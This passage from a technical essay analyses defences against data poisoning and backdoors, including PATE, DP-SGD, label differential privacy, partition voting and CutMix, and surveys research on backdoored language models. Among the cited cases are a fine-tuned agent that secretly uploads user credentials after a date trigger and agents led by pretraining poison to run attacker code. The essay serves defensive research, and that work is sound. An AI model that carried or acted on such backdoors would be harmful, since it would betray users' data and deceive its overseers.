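$$a - b > 2\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{k}{n}\right)^{s}\right),$$

apart from tiny rounding terms. This is the same margin rule, since the bracket on the right is the share of models that saw any poison. A lead of 120 votes in 200 is a lead of 60 percentage points. With MNIST's 60,000 images and samples of 30, it withstands 709 altered images. With samples of 100 it withstands 213, though the models are more accurate and so the leads are usually larger.

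With 1,000 models, each trained on a random sample of 100 examples, Jia and colleagues guaranteed the correct label for 91.1% of MNIST test images against 100 poisoned examples. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence because the samples are random. They also compared bagging with the theorem of Ma and colleagues on the easier task of telling ones from sevens, using DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ for the private models. With 50 poisoned examples, bagging guaranteed 96.95% accuracy and the privacy theorem guaranteed 0%. The 0% is unsurprising, since the theorem's multiplier is $e^{50 \times 0.3}$, or about 3.3 million. These results compare what can be proved about each method, and don't show that the private models would actually have failed.

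There may be little room to improve on voting in general. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is right, Deep Partition Aggregation comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible.

These accuracy figures are for clean test images. For a triggered image, the margin rule applies to the votes on that image and guarantees the label that the ensemble would have given the same triggered image after clean training. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate the vote margins on triggered images in advance. Some later methods address this by combining partitions with noise on the input.

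### Five settings, tested on CIFAR-10

PATE adds a vote threshold, noise and a student to an ensemble of this kind. Razmi and colleagues used 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as the student's public data and split the other 40,000 among 200 teachers, giving them 200 images each. They poisoned half of the base class, as in their DP-SGD tests. By default, they set both noise levels and the vote threshold to zero and had the teachers label all 10,000 public images. They again published the results as curves.

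Using more teachers lowered both clean accuracy and the attack success rate. Each teacher had less data, so it was less accurate, and the teachers agreed less often on the target label for triggered images.

Making fewer queries to the teachers also lowered both the student's accuracy and the attack's success rate, because the student had fewer labelled images to learn from and fewer of them carried the trigger. Razmi and colleagues used 10,000 queries, while the original PATE experiments used 1,000 or fewer, because a small number would have removed much of the poison by itself and made the comparison with other methods unfair.

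A high vote threshold cut the ASR. The preprint describes the effect on accuracy as a minimal loss in one sentence and as a gain in the next, so it was probably small either way. For the later comparison of methods, the preprint lists a threshold of 180 out of 200 for CIFAR-10 and 150 for MNIST.

**Selection noise.** If the threshold stayed at its default of zero in this sweep, selection noise could discard an image only by pushing its highest vote count below zero. At a standard deviation of 175, that happens to 13% of the images on which all 200 teachers agree and 28% of those with a top count of 100. Triggered images are so only a little more likely to be discarded than clean ones, and we can't learn much from the sweep about how selection noise works with a positive threshold.

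Noise on the final vote counts defeated the backdoor only when there was a lot of it, and accuracy fell as a result. With ten classes and a standard deviation of 175, even an image on which all 200 teachers agree gets the agreed label only about 39% of the time. The student can average out some of these errors over 10,000 images, but most of the labels it learns from are wrong. The privacy guarantee was also modest, with $\varepsilon$ still at 4, because 10,000 answers use up a lot of the privacy budget.

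PATE with a threshold and no noise performed best of all the methods and privacy budgets that Razmi and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10. Against a weaker attack, with 10% of the base class poisoned, it kept the ASR to at most 1% at a clean accuracy of 85.02%. Its $\varepsilon$ is infinite because, without noise, one training example can change a label with certainty. A single teacher can decide a plain vote, as Papernot and colleagues pointed out when they introduced PATE. In the published version of their paper, Razmi and colleagues attribute the result to the ensemble of teachers and the student.

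PATE's threshold is easier to set in practice than DP-SGD's clipping norm, which is hard to choose without knowing the attack. Raising the threshold lowered the ASR and hardly affected accuracy, so a defender who knows nothing about the trigger can raise it until clean accuracy starts to drop.

### Why the vote worked when every teacher had seen the trigger

The partition argument can't explain this result, because almost certainly all 200 teachers had poisoned images. The attack poisoned 5% of all the images. If the poison is spread evenly, each teacher's 200 images include about ten poisoned ones, along with ten clean images of the base class and 20 clean images of each other class. The chance that a given teacher has no poisoned image is $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.004%. Under the margin rule, we therefore have to assume that the attacker controls every vote.

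The weaker attack, which poisons 1% of all images, still affects far too many teachers for any guarantee. The average teacher has two poisoned images, and only about 27 of the 200 teachers have none.

A more likely explanation is that the teachers were poor students of the trigger. Ten examples are not many to learn from, and training runs on different data will pick up a faint pattern to different degrees. Some teachers learn the trigger well, others partly, and others not at all. On clean images, by contrast, most of them agree, partly because they probably all started from the same pretrained ResNet50 features. (The CIFAR-10 models of Levine and Feizi that also had 200 images each, but no pretraining, averaged only 35.2%.)

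Here is an invented example with ship as the base class and frog as the target class:

| Public image | Votes for ship | Votes for frog | Other votes | Label with no threshold | Label with a threshold of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ship | 188 | 1 | 11 | ship | ship |
| Ship with the patch | 70 | 115 | 15 | frog | none |

Without the threshold, the vote makes the backdoor stronger. The patch causes only 115 of the 200 teachers (57.5%) to vote for frog, but that majority always produces a frog label. If most triggered ships get similar votes, the student trains on a nearly consistent set of examples that connect the patch with frogs. The threshold removes these images from the student's training data, so the attacker needs 180 teachers to vote for frog instead of a simple majority.

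This also explains why more teachers lowered the ASR in the sweep, where there was no threshold. Doubling the number of teachers leaves the share of poisoned images in each part at 5%, but each teacher has about five of them instead of ten, so fewer teachers learn the trigger. Once the teachers that learned it are a minority, the others outvote them.

The threshold would fail against a trigger that the teachers learn reliably. If 95% of them learned it, a ship with the patch would get about 190 votes for frog and pass the check as easily as an ordinary ship. Teachers could learn the trigger this reliably if the patch were more conspicuous, or if there were fewer teachers with more data each.

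PATE probably did better without noise because noise makes the threshold less useful. In the runs where Razmi and colleagues varied the number of queries to control the privacy budget, the selection noise was 100 and the result noise 25. At those settings, the ordinary ship in the table passes the check 53% of the time and the triggered one 26% of the time. A triggered ship that passes is labeled a frog about nine times out of ten, so almost a quarter of the triggered ships would reach the student as frogs. Without noise, the threshold would have stopped them all. PATE's clean accuracy was also low at $\varepsilon = 1$, where they controlled the budget by adding noise.

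All of this is inference, because Razmi and colleagues report how the student performed but not how the teachers voted. Counting the teachers' votes on triggered images would settle whether it is right. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) offers some support. It tested partition ensembles against patch backdoors and also concluded that they resist attacks in practice for a different reason than the one behind the guarantee.

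An attacker might try to design poison that sways more teachers than a simple patch does. The closest evidence comes from *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024), which used poisoned points to measure how much private information PATE leaks. Points designed to change the teachers' answers to many queries did no better than plain mislabelled ones, though the paper leaves stronger attacks to future work.

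### What if the public images had been clean?

The explanation above assumes that the student's public images include some with the trigger. Razmi and colleagues don't say this outright, but several of their remarks make sense only if it is true. They write that fewer queries mean fewer backdoors for the student. They also averaged over ten runs because results varied with the random subset of public images used, which they attributed to different triggered images in each subset. If the poison was spread evenly, about 500 of the 10,000 public images carried the patch, which would be half of the base class, the same proportion as in the original attack.

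This is a harsh test for PATE because the student trains on many public images that contain the trigger. The student doesn't use their original labels, but if the teachers label them as the target class, it learns the backdoor.

If the public images had been clean, the student would have had no example that links the patch to a label. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested nearly this case in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, with a single backdoored teacher and no vote. They trained a student to match the teacher's output on 5,000 clean, unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. For the BadNets attack, the ASR fell from 99.93% in the teacher to 3.00% in the student, while accuracy fell from 92.76% to 92.15%. For three other attacks, the student's ASR was between 1.8% and 4.9%. Their student started with some of the teacher's weights and learned from the teacher's full probabilities. A PATE student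 gets only a label for each image, so it has fewer ways to inherit a backdoor.

If the public images had been clean, the attack success rate would probably have been close to the ordinary error rate, whatever the threshold, the noise or the number of teachers. Training a student on those images would have been enough of a defence by itself. The threshold made a large difference in the experiment, so the public set must have contained the trigger.

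For anyone using PATE, this makes the source of the public images at least as important as the privacy settings. If an attacker can poison the private data but not the public data, PATE should do better than it did in these tests. That assumption is less safe for images collected from the web, where an attacker can post triggered images without controlling their labels.

Clean teachers don't remove that risk. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the attacker puts manipulated images with a trigger into the data used to train a student to copy its teacher, and the student acquires a backdoor even though the teacher has none. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was about 75% when the attacker replaced 10% of the source-class images and above 95% when the attacker replaced all of them. Clean accuracy stayed near 75% throughout. The attack had to mislead only one teacher,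 but against PATE it would have to mislead enough separately trained teachers to pass the threshold, which nobody seems to have tried.

Some backdoors can pass from teacher to student. *BackWeak* (2025) plants a backdoor by fine-tuning the teacher. At a high learning rate, the teacher's attack success rate (ASR) was 100%, but the student's was as low as 3.64%. At a much lower learning rate, the student's ASR rose above 97%. In PATE the defender trains the teachers, so an attacker who can only poison data cannot choose the learning rate. But training a student does not reliably remove backdoors planted by an attacker who can do more than poison data.

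### Later tests on text and language models

Later work has mostly kept the vote but dropped the noise. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (Gupta and Krishna, 2023) tests Deep Partition Aggregation on BERT, and a version with a student that is close to noiseless PATE. In that version, the separate models relabel the entire training set, including the poisoned texts. The student's label for each text is the share of votes for each class. If the models disagree on a text, its label is split between classes, whereas PATE's threshold would have discarded the text.

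The experiments used the SST-2 film reviews, MNLI (classifying whether one sentence follows from another) and the Enron emails (classifying spam). The trigger was a meaningless string, and the attacker also changed the labels. Undefended BERT had an attack success rate (ASR) of about 100% on all three datasets, with clean accuracies of 95.3%, 84.3% and 99.4%. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

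| Dataset | Parts | Vote | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 5 | 94.0 / 76.2 | 94.4 / 83.5 |
| SST-2 | 100 | 87.8 / 16.8 | 88.3 / 13.6 |
| MNLI | 2 | 82.3 / 53.6 | 83.8 / 81.1 |
| MNLI | 20 | 79.0 / 10.5 | 79.5 / 10.0 |
| Enron | 5 | 97.5 / 60.2 | 98.1 / 65.6 |
| Enron | 100 | 95.5 / 12.9 | 96.7 / 11.8 |

When the training data was split into few parts, the backdoor mostly survived, and the student was worse than the vote. The backdoor nearly disappeared with many parts. Some of the remaining ASR comes from ordinary classification errors. On SST-2, the student gets 11.7% of clean texts wrong, so the trigger explains little of the 13.6% ASR. On MNLI, a 20.5% error rate split evenly between the two wrong labels would give an ASR of about 10%, which matches the measured value. A clear part of the backdoor seems to remain only on Enron, where the student is 96.7% accurate.

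The partition argument doesn't explain these results either. Fewer than 300 poisoned texts gave an ASR of 100% on undefended BERT. If Gupta and Krishna used close to 300 on SST-2, each of the 100 models had about three on average among its 606 texts, and only around one model in twenty had none. Most of the models would then have been trained on the trigger, but not often enough to learn it. This fits the explanation for PATE, and here no threshold contributed to the defense.

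Ghitu and Wicker applied the vote to language models that generate text. Their models vote on each token, and the winner must again lead by more than twice the number of changed training examples. Generating text adds a complication, because changing one early token changes the context for all the later ones. In tests with practical backdoors, splitting and voting cut the attack's success from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is speed, since every model has to run for every token. PATE avoids this by training a student.

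Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, did the same for language models. They fine-tuned one teacher on each source of data, generated new training answers from what the teachers agreed on, and trained a fresh student on those answers. In their tests, all four teachers learned the same useful task, and one to three of them also learned to give harmful medical advice. This behaviour was not a backdoor with a trigger, but the results show how a threshold performs as more teachers go bad. Under a rule that needed the support of three teachers, 1 of 80 answers was bad with one bad teacher, 13 with two and 36 with three. A stricter rule kept a change from the original model only if all four teachers moved in the same direction. Students trained under that rule gave bad medical answers 2.5% to 5.0% of the time, even with three bad teachers.

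Their way of dividing the data might also improve PATE. Razmi and colleagues' poison was scattered over all 200 teachers, which is the worst case for a vote. If the defender knows who supplied each example and gives all of one supplier's data to the same teacher, a malicious supplier can win only one vote however many examples they poison, and the margin rule applies again. But each teacher would then see only certain suppliers' data, so the teachers would differ more and clean images might pass the threshold less often. Narang and colleagues also warn that one attacker can pose as several suppliers.

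## How the number of poisoned examples changes the result

In most of their tests, Razmi and colleagues poisoned half of the base class, which is a very strong attack. A real attacker would probably poison less to avoid notice, so the researchers also varied the share of the base class that carried the trigger, keeping the privacy budget fixed at $\varepsilon = 1$.

When at most 10% of the base class was poisoned, the attack failed against DP-SGD and two label-DP methods, ALIBI and LP-2ST, though accuracy fell by about 10%. As the poisoned share grew, the attack success rate rose and clean accuracy barely changed.

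In CIFAR-10, 10% of one class is 500 images, or 1% of the training set. The chart's caption gives the share as a percentage of the training data, but 10% of the training data would be the entire base class. Clean accuracy stayed flat, which isn't surprising because the base class makes up only a tenth of the test images. A model that got half of that class wrong would lose only about five points of overall accuracy.

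The theorem of Ma and colleagues, which ties the attacker's limit to the number of poisoned examples, does not explain the protection that Razmi and colleagues observed. Razmi and colleagues write that their result is compatible with the theorem, but the two agree only in direction. For 500 images at $\varepsilon = 1$, the theorem allows the attacker to divide the expected cost by $e^{500}$, a number with 218 digits, and even the tighter group privacy bound gives no useful limit beyond about twenty images. An ASR of 100% would have been just as compatible with the theorem as the observed ASR of nearly zero.

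### A share and a count

The bound depends on the number of poisoned examples, $k$, not on the size of the training set, $N$. It is therefore the same for 500 poisoned images among 50,000 (1%) as for 500 among five million (0.01%). Most backdoor experiments keep the training set fixed and add poisoned examples, so the share and the count rise together and we can't tell from the results which one matters.

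In DP-SGD, a rough calculation connects the two. A batch of $L$ examples contains $kL/N$ poisoned ones on average, and each can push the weights by at most the clipping norm $C$. If they all push in the same direction for $T$ steps, the pushes add up to $TkLC/N$. The noise in that direction partly cancels from step to step, so it only grows to about $\sigma C\sqrt{T}$. Dividing one by the other gives

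$$\frac{\text{push}}{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{k}{N}\cdot\frac{L\sqrt{T}}{\sigma} .$$

If the batch size, the number of steps and the noise multiplier stay fixed, this ratio depends on the share $k/N$ of poisoned examples. Unless the noise is very small, $L\sqrt{T}/(N\sigma)$ is roughly the $\mu$ of Gaussian differential privacy for one example, so the ratio is about $k\mu$. If the defender instead fixes the privacy budget, and therefore $\mu$, the ratio depends on the count $k$. A defender with a larger dataset can reach the same $\varepsilon$ with less noise, which makes a fixed share of poisoned examples more effective.

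At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\mu$ is about 0.27, so 500 poisoned images could push the weights 135 times as far as the typical noise. Noise alone could not have hidden a push that large, but the attack still failed, probably because the poisoned gradients never came close to this worst case.

One reason is that the clean images counteract the poisoned ones. In a batch of 512 with 10% of the base class poisoned, there are on average five poisoned images and 46 clean images of that class. Until the network learns to detect the patch, it classifies both groups alike, and their gradients push that classification in opposite directions. Clipping limits the length of each gradient, so longer gradients can't make up for the small number of poisoned images. When half of the class is poisoned, the groups are equal in size and the counteracting effect is much weaker. The privacy bound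 doesn't account for this effect because it has to hold for any clean data, including data that doesn't counteract the poison at all.

Hong and colleagues saw a similar change with another kind of poisoning, where clipping stopped a single poisoned record but not several.

### A tenfold increase in poison against a language model

Waheed and colleagues covered a wider range of counts in their Llama experiment. The table gives the ASR for each of them.

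| Poisoned records | Share of training set | No defence | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01% | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 0.1% | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 1% | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 5% | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD seems to have made the attack harder but not impossible. Without a defence, the attack's success rate passed 50% somewhere between 6 and 67 poisoned records. With DP-SGD, this took around 673, at least ten times as many.

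They write that this pattern follows the group privacy bound, but their results are evidence against that. The product of $\varepsilon$ and the number of poisoned records, which largely determines the bound, is 536 for 67 records at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 673 for 673 records at $\varepsilon = 1$. If the bound governed the outcome, the two runs should have had similar ASRs, but the ASRs were 3.6% and 50.2%, respectively. Going from 67 to 673 records raised the ASR by about fifty points at either value of $\varepsilon$, far more than changing $\varepsilon$ did.

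The share of poisoned examples doesn't predict the outcome across experiments either. At $\varepsilon = 1$, poisoning 1% of the training set achieved nothing against the CIFAR-10 classifier but worked half of the time against Llama. The two experiments used very different models, triggers and tasks, so a poisoning rate that fails against one private model may work against another.

### 250 documents are enough for models of very different sizes

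Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, from huge collections of text, much of it from the public web. Before 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by varying the amount of clean text while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed.

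The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text. For each of these eight set-ups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

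A poisoned document consisted of the beginning of an ordinary document, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is high for text that is hard to predict.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell by a factor of more than 20 with no clear loss of effect.

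Fine-tuning gave similar results. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German after a trigger more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Under a formula fitted to the Llama-3.1-8B results, a hundred times as much data requires only three or four more poisoned examples, though other formulas could fit as well. The learning rate mattered much more than dataset size. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for GPT-3.5-turbo from 20 to 90.

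A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract the backdoor. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a more mathematical explanation, using an exactly solvable model of a single artificial neuron. If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, an attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong to reach the same ASR against a model with fixed features. Against a model that learns its own features, the trigger only has to be about three times as strong, because the model can develop a detector for it. The poisoned share still matters in this theory, so the theory explains a weak dependence on the share but not a complete lack of one.

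Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that a model's loss of quality on clean text grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share of its training data. A fixed number of poisoned documents therefore does less visible harm in a larger corpus, though the backdoor may work just as well.

### The constant depends on the behaviour

Later experiments mostly support the importance of the number of poisoned examples, but the number needed varies a great deal. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model to act as a software agent that secretly uploads the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. They varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately across 161 runs. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common from about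 1,000. Even 750 poisoned examples that made up 49% of the data were not enough. However, the clean data ranged only from 795 to 3,181 examples, a much narrower range than Souly and colleagues tested.

The share of poisoned examples affected how well the attack stayed hidden. Of the backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

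At the other extreme, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports an attack success rate above 90% with 23 poisoned examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and with 15 or fewer in a 7-billion-parameter model.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder task. They poisoned only the pretraining data, and the backdoor had to survive three later stages of clean training and then make an agent download and run the attacker's code. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt ran the code. In a four-billion-parameter model with a rare string as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts when 0.1% of the corpus, or about 500,000 documents, was poisoned. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as made the earlier models produce gibberish, it succeeded on 1.4%.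 These are single runs, and they did not vary the amount of clean text, so they don't contradict the finding that the count matters. But they suggest that 250 documents may be enough only for an easy behaviour.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on the trigger. When the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which can occur in a user's own request, poisoning 0.1% of the corpus gave an average success rate of 92.7%.

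The last column of the next table gives the largest $\varepsilon$ at which group privacy would limit the attacker to a tenfold increase in the chance of success. The calculation ignores $\delta$ and treats each poisoned example or document as one unit.

| Attack | Stage | Poisoned examples for a working backdoor | Necessary $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, 1.5 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | 23 | 0.1 |
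| Souly and colleagues, switch to German | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | Pretraining | 250 or fewer | 0.009 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, hidden upload | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 | 0.002 |
| Hu and colleagues, malicious code, rare trigger | Pretraining | Well over 2,500 | Below 0.001 |

Difficult behaviours take more poisoned examples to plant. Differential privacy's bound on the effect of those examples weakens as their number grows, so these behaviours are also harder to rule out by proof.

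### What private pretraining would guarantee

The privacy guarantee of Google's *VaultGemma*, $\varepsilon \le 2$, applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, so it falls far short of covering 250 poisoned documents. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. A document of that length placed at random touches 2.6 sequences on average, so 250 of them would affect about 660 sequences.

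At $\varepsilon = 2$, the group privacy multiplier for 660 sequences is $e^{1320}$, which has 574 digits. If the guarantee covered whole documents, the multiplier would be $e^{500}$, which is also too large to be useful. To keep the multiplier down to 10 for 660 sequences, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.0035, nearly 600 times smaller than the budget Google used. Any repeated documents would raise the number of sequences above 660.

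The attack could still fail against a privately trained model. DP-SGD stopped an attack with 67 poisoned records on Llama at budgets where the bound was just as uninformative. But nobody seems to have tested private pretraining against the attack. Souly and colleagues neither tried it nor listed it among possible defences, and the closest substitute is the fine-tuning experiment by Waheed and colleagues. Google found no memorised text when it tested *VaultGemma* on a sample of about a million training texts. That is weak evidence about backdoors, because the attacker only needs the model to learn a pattern shared by 250 documents, not to memorise any one of them.

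It is also unclear whether a near-constant number of poisoned documents would still be enough to plant a backdoor under private training. Adding clean text does little to weaken a backdoor in ordinary training, but DP-SGD adds noise at every step, including steps with no poisoned documents. By the rough formula above, a corpus 20 times as large would cut the ratio of push to noise by a factor of about 4.5, if the batch size, the noise multiplier and the number of passes through the data stayed the same. Making the batches 20 times as large too would leave the ratio unchanged. An experiment could settle this by repeating the test on the smaller models with DP-SGD and varying the amount of clean text and the number of poisoned documents separately.

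## What the protection costs in accuracy, privacy and time

Private training reduces accuracy on clean data somewhat and usually takes more computing time. Razmi and colleagues looked to label differential privacy (Label-DP) to lessen these drawbacks, and compared two Label-DP methods with DP-SGD and PATE against the same backdoor.

### Protecting only the labels

Label-DP uses the same inequality as ordinary differential privacy, but two datasets count as neighbours only if they differ in the label of one example, so the images get no protection. This suits a recommendation service whose user profiles are public but whose ratings are private. Because only the labels are protected, training needs less noise, so it usually converges faster and loses less accuracy.

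Razmi and colleagues expected Label-DP to resist backdoors because a patch only becomes a trigger when the model learns from the attacker's labels to associate it with the target class. Label-DP limits how much any single label can affect the model, so it should weaken that association.

The simplest Label-DP method is randomised response. With $m$ classes, the program keeps each label with probability

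$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + m - 1}$$

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other classes at random. With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 1$, only 23% of labels survive, and each wrong class receives 8.5%. This hurts accuracy and does nothing to single out the poison. If the attacker has labelled patched ships as frogs, "frog" is still their most common label, just as "ship" is still the most common label of plain ships.

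LP-2ST, a two-stage version, uses what a first model has learned to randomise less:

1. Split the training data into two parts.
2. Apply randomised response to the labels of the first part and train a model on it.
3. For each image in the second part, use this model to list the most likely classes.
4. Randomise the image's label within that list only. If the given label isn't on the list, draw one from the list.
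5. Train the final model on the randomised labels.

With two classes on the list and $\varepsilon = 1$, a label survives 73% of the time instead of 23%. The algorithm picks the list length that gives the true label the best chance of being output, based on the first model's confidence. If that model's confidence in its top class is above about 73%, the best list has one entry, and the given label has no effect. A patched image of a ship that the first model classifies as a ship with that much confidence then gets the label "ship", whatever label the attacker gave it.

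LP-2ST can undo the poisoning, provided that the first model has not learned the trigger. This may explain why lowering the "temperature", which makes the first model's predictions more confident, raised clean accuracy and also lowered the attack success rate (ASR). The result surprised Razmi and colleagues, who similarly guess that the first model ranks the base and target classes highest for a poisoned image, and that more confident predictions favour the base class.

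ALIBI writes each label as ten numbers, with a one for the given class and zeros for the rest. It adds Laplace noise to all ten once, before training. At each training step, it uses Bayes' rule to estimate the true label from the noisy numbers and the model's current prediction. Relabelling an image changes two of the ten numbers by one each, so noise of scale $2/\varepsilon$ is enough for privacy. With that noise, a label can shift the estimated odds between two classes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is 7.4 at $\varepsilon = 2$.

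Suppose the model gives a patched image of a ship a 95% chance of being a ship and a 1% chance of being a frog. The attacker's label can raise the chance of "frog" to about 7% at most, so training still treats the image as a ship. However, 2,500 patched images together may gradually shift the model's predictions toward "frog". Against that larger attack, adding more noise in ALIBI reduced accuracy and the attack success rate roughly in proportion.

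### Attacks that leave the labels alone

A BadNets attacker changes pixels as well as labels, so the poisoned dataset and the clean one are not neighbours under Label-DP. The guarantee still applies indirectly. Restoring the patched images' correct labels produces a dataset that differs from the poisoned one only in $k$ labels and has no backdoor, because its patched ships are labelled "ship". Group privacy then limits the attacker as before, with the same fast-growing multiplier $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

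In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the patch to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. Label-DP limits only the effect of changing labels, so it guarantees nothing against this attack at any $\varepsilon$. In practice, LP-2ST would probably preserve the poison, since its first model should recognise a patched frog as a frog.

Backdoor attacks can work well against an undefended model. In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) added a 4-by-4-pixel patch to 500 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of the target class. The model then assigned 45.6% of patched images from another class to the target class. When they patched the whole target class, the rate was 98.3%.

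Nobody seems to have tested Label-DP against a clean-label backdoor. Razmi and colleagues used only relabelled images, and for future work they suggest label-flipping attacks, which Label-DP should handle best.

### The price of an ASR below 1%

To compare the methods fairly, Razmi and colleagues poisoned 10% of the base class in CIFAR-10 and looked for the largest $\varepsilon$ at which the ASR stayed at or below 1% for each method. An undefended model had a clean accuracy of 91.24%.

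| Method | Clean accuracy | Points lost | $\varepsilon$ | What $\varepsilon$ protects | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIBI | 89.53% | 1.7 | 2 | Labels | 59 s |
| DP-SGD | 88.67% | 2.6 | 2 | Whole examples | 140 s |
| PATE | 85.02% | 6.2 | Infinite | Nothing | 220 s |
| LP-2ST | 79.9% | 11.3 | 0.9 | Labels | 58 s |

The 91.24% comes from Razmi and colleagues' main setup, which poisoned half of the base class, so the losses are approximate. ALIBI and DP-SGD differ by less than one percentage point, and they don't report how much results varied between runs. They found Label-DP less stable than the other methods, so they averaged its results over ten runs.

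The ranking of the methods also depends on the attack. With half of the base class poisoned, LP-2ST at $\varepsilon = 1$ had 78% accuracy and an attack success rate of 39%, which the paper highlights as a good result for such a strong attack. ALIBI, the most accurate method in the table, had no comparable setting. A defender who doesn't know how many examples are poisoned therefore can't simply choose ALIBI for its accuracy.

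The Label-DP methods are faster because they only alter labels and then train with ordinary gradients. DP-SGD has to compute and clip a separate gradient for every example. PATE has to train 200 teachers and then collect each teacher's vote on each of the 10,000 public images. All four times are short because training changed only the network's last layers. Razmi and colleagues expect time to become a bottleneck for DP-SGD and PATE when the whole network has to be trained. They give no time for undefended training, so the table doesn't show how much time each method adds.

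### Two meanings of ε

ALIBI and DP-SGD both have $\varepsilon = 2$ in the table, but they don't give the same privacy. DP-SGD limits what the model can reveal about a whole training example, including whether it was in the data, while ALIBI limits only what the model can reveal about the example's label. A model trained with ALIBI could memorise a patient's scan and still satisfy Label-DP, as long as the diagnosis stayed private.

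DP-SGD's guarantee covers any change to an example, including a change to its label, so it also provides Label-DP. (The $\varepsilon$ may double if the original guarantee covers adding or removing an example, since a relabelling then counts as two changes.) ALIBI's guarantee covers only labels, and no value of $\varepsilon$ extends it to whole examples. Razmi and colleagues therefore rank the methods by accuracy and ASR, not by $\varepsilon$.

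The best setting against backdoors is also rarely the best for privacy. Someone who worries only about backdoors wants the largest $\varepsilon$ that stops the attack, because more noise lowers accuracy. For DP-SGD, that was $\varepsilon = 2$. The attack also failed at $\varepsilon = 1$, but accuracy fell by about 10%. A law or a promise to users may still require the smaller $\varepsilon$ for privacy, despite that loss.

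PATE worked best with no noise, a setting that provides no privacy. For a defender who needs both privacy and protection against backdoors, DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 2$ is the better choice and is also more accurate.

### Cutting and mixing the training images

Data augmentation, which Razmi and colleagues left out of their tests because it weakens backdoors by itself, may protect a model with fewer drawbacks than differential privacy. Two strong forms combine pairs of images. Mixup averages their pixels and their labels with the same weights. CutMix pastes a random rectangle from one image onto another and weights the two labels by area, so an image that is 70% truck and 30% deer gets a label of 0.7 truck and 0.3 deer.

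*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested both against the clean-label patch on CIFAR-10. The follow-up, *DP-InstaHide*, repeated the test with 20 runs instead of four and added two filters that try to find and remove poisoned images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR), in percent.

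| Training | 10% of target class patched | All of target class patched |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3 / 45.6 | 85.0 / 98.3 |
| Mixup | 94.4 / 23.9 | 85.3 / 99.8 |
| CutMix | 95.1 / 7.0 | 94.2 / 14.1 |
| Spectral signatures (filter) | 92.3 / 48.3 | – |
| Activation clustering (filter) | 89.4 / 44.0 | – |

CutMix did well because it often covers the patch or cuts it up, and produces pieces of the target class with no patch in them. The model then has to learn what the class itself looks like. Mixup leaves a fainter copy of the whole patch in every mixture, and that copy still reliably predicts the label when the whole class carries the patch.

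CutMix raised accuracy by 9 points when the whole class was patched, but a defender shouldn't expect that much. The undefended model had learned the patch instead of the class, so it probably failed on nearly all clean images of that class, which made up a tenth of the test set. With 10% of the class patched, the gain was under one point. Still, no private method in Razmi and colleagues' comparison raised accuracy at all. CutMix's protection is also less certain than it appears in the table, since ASRs with CutMix were higher in the 2020 experiments, at 23% and 36%.

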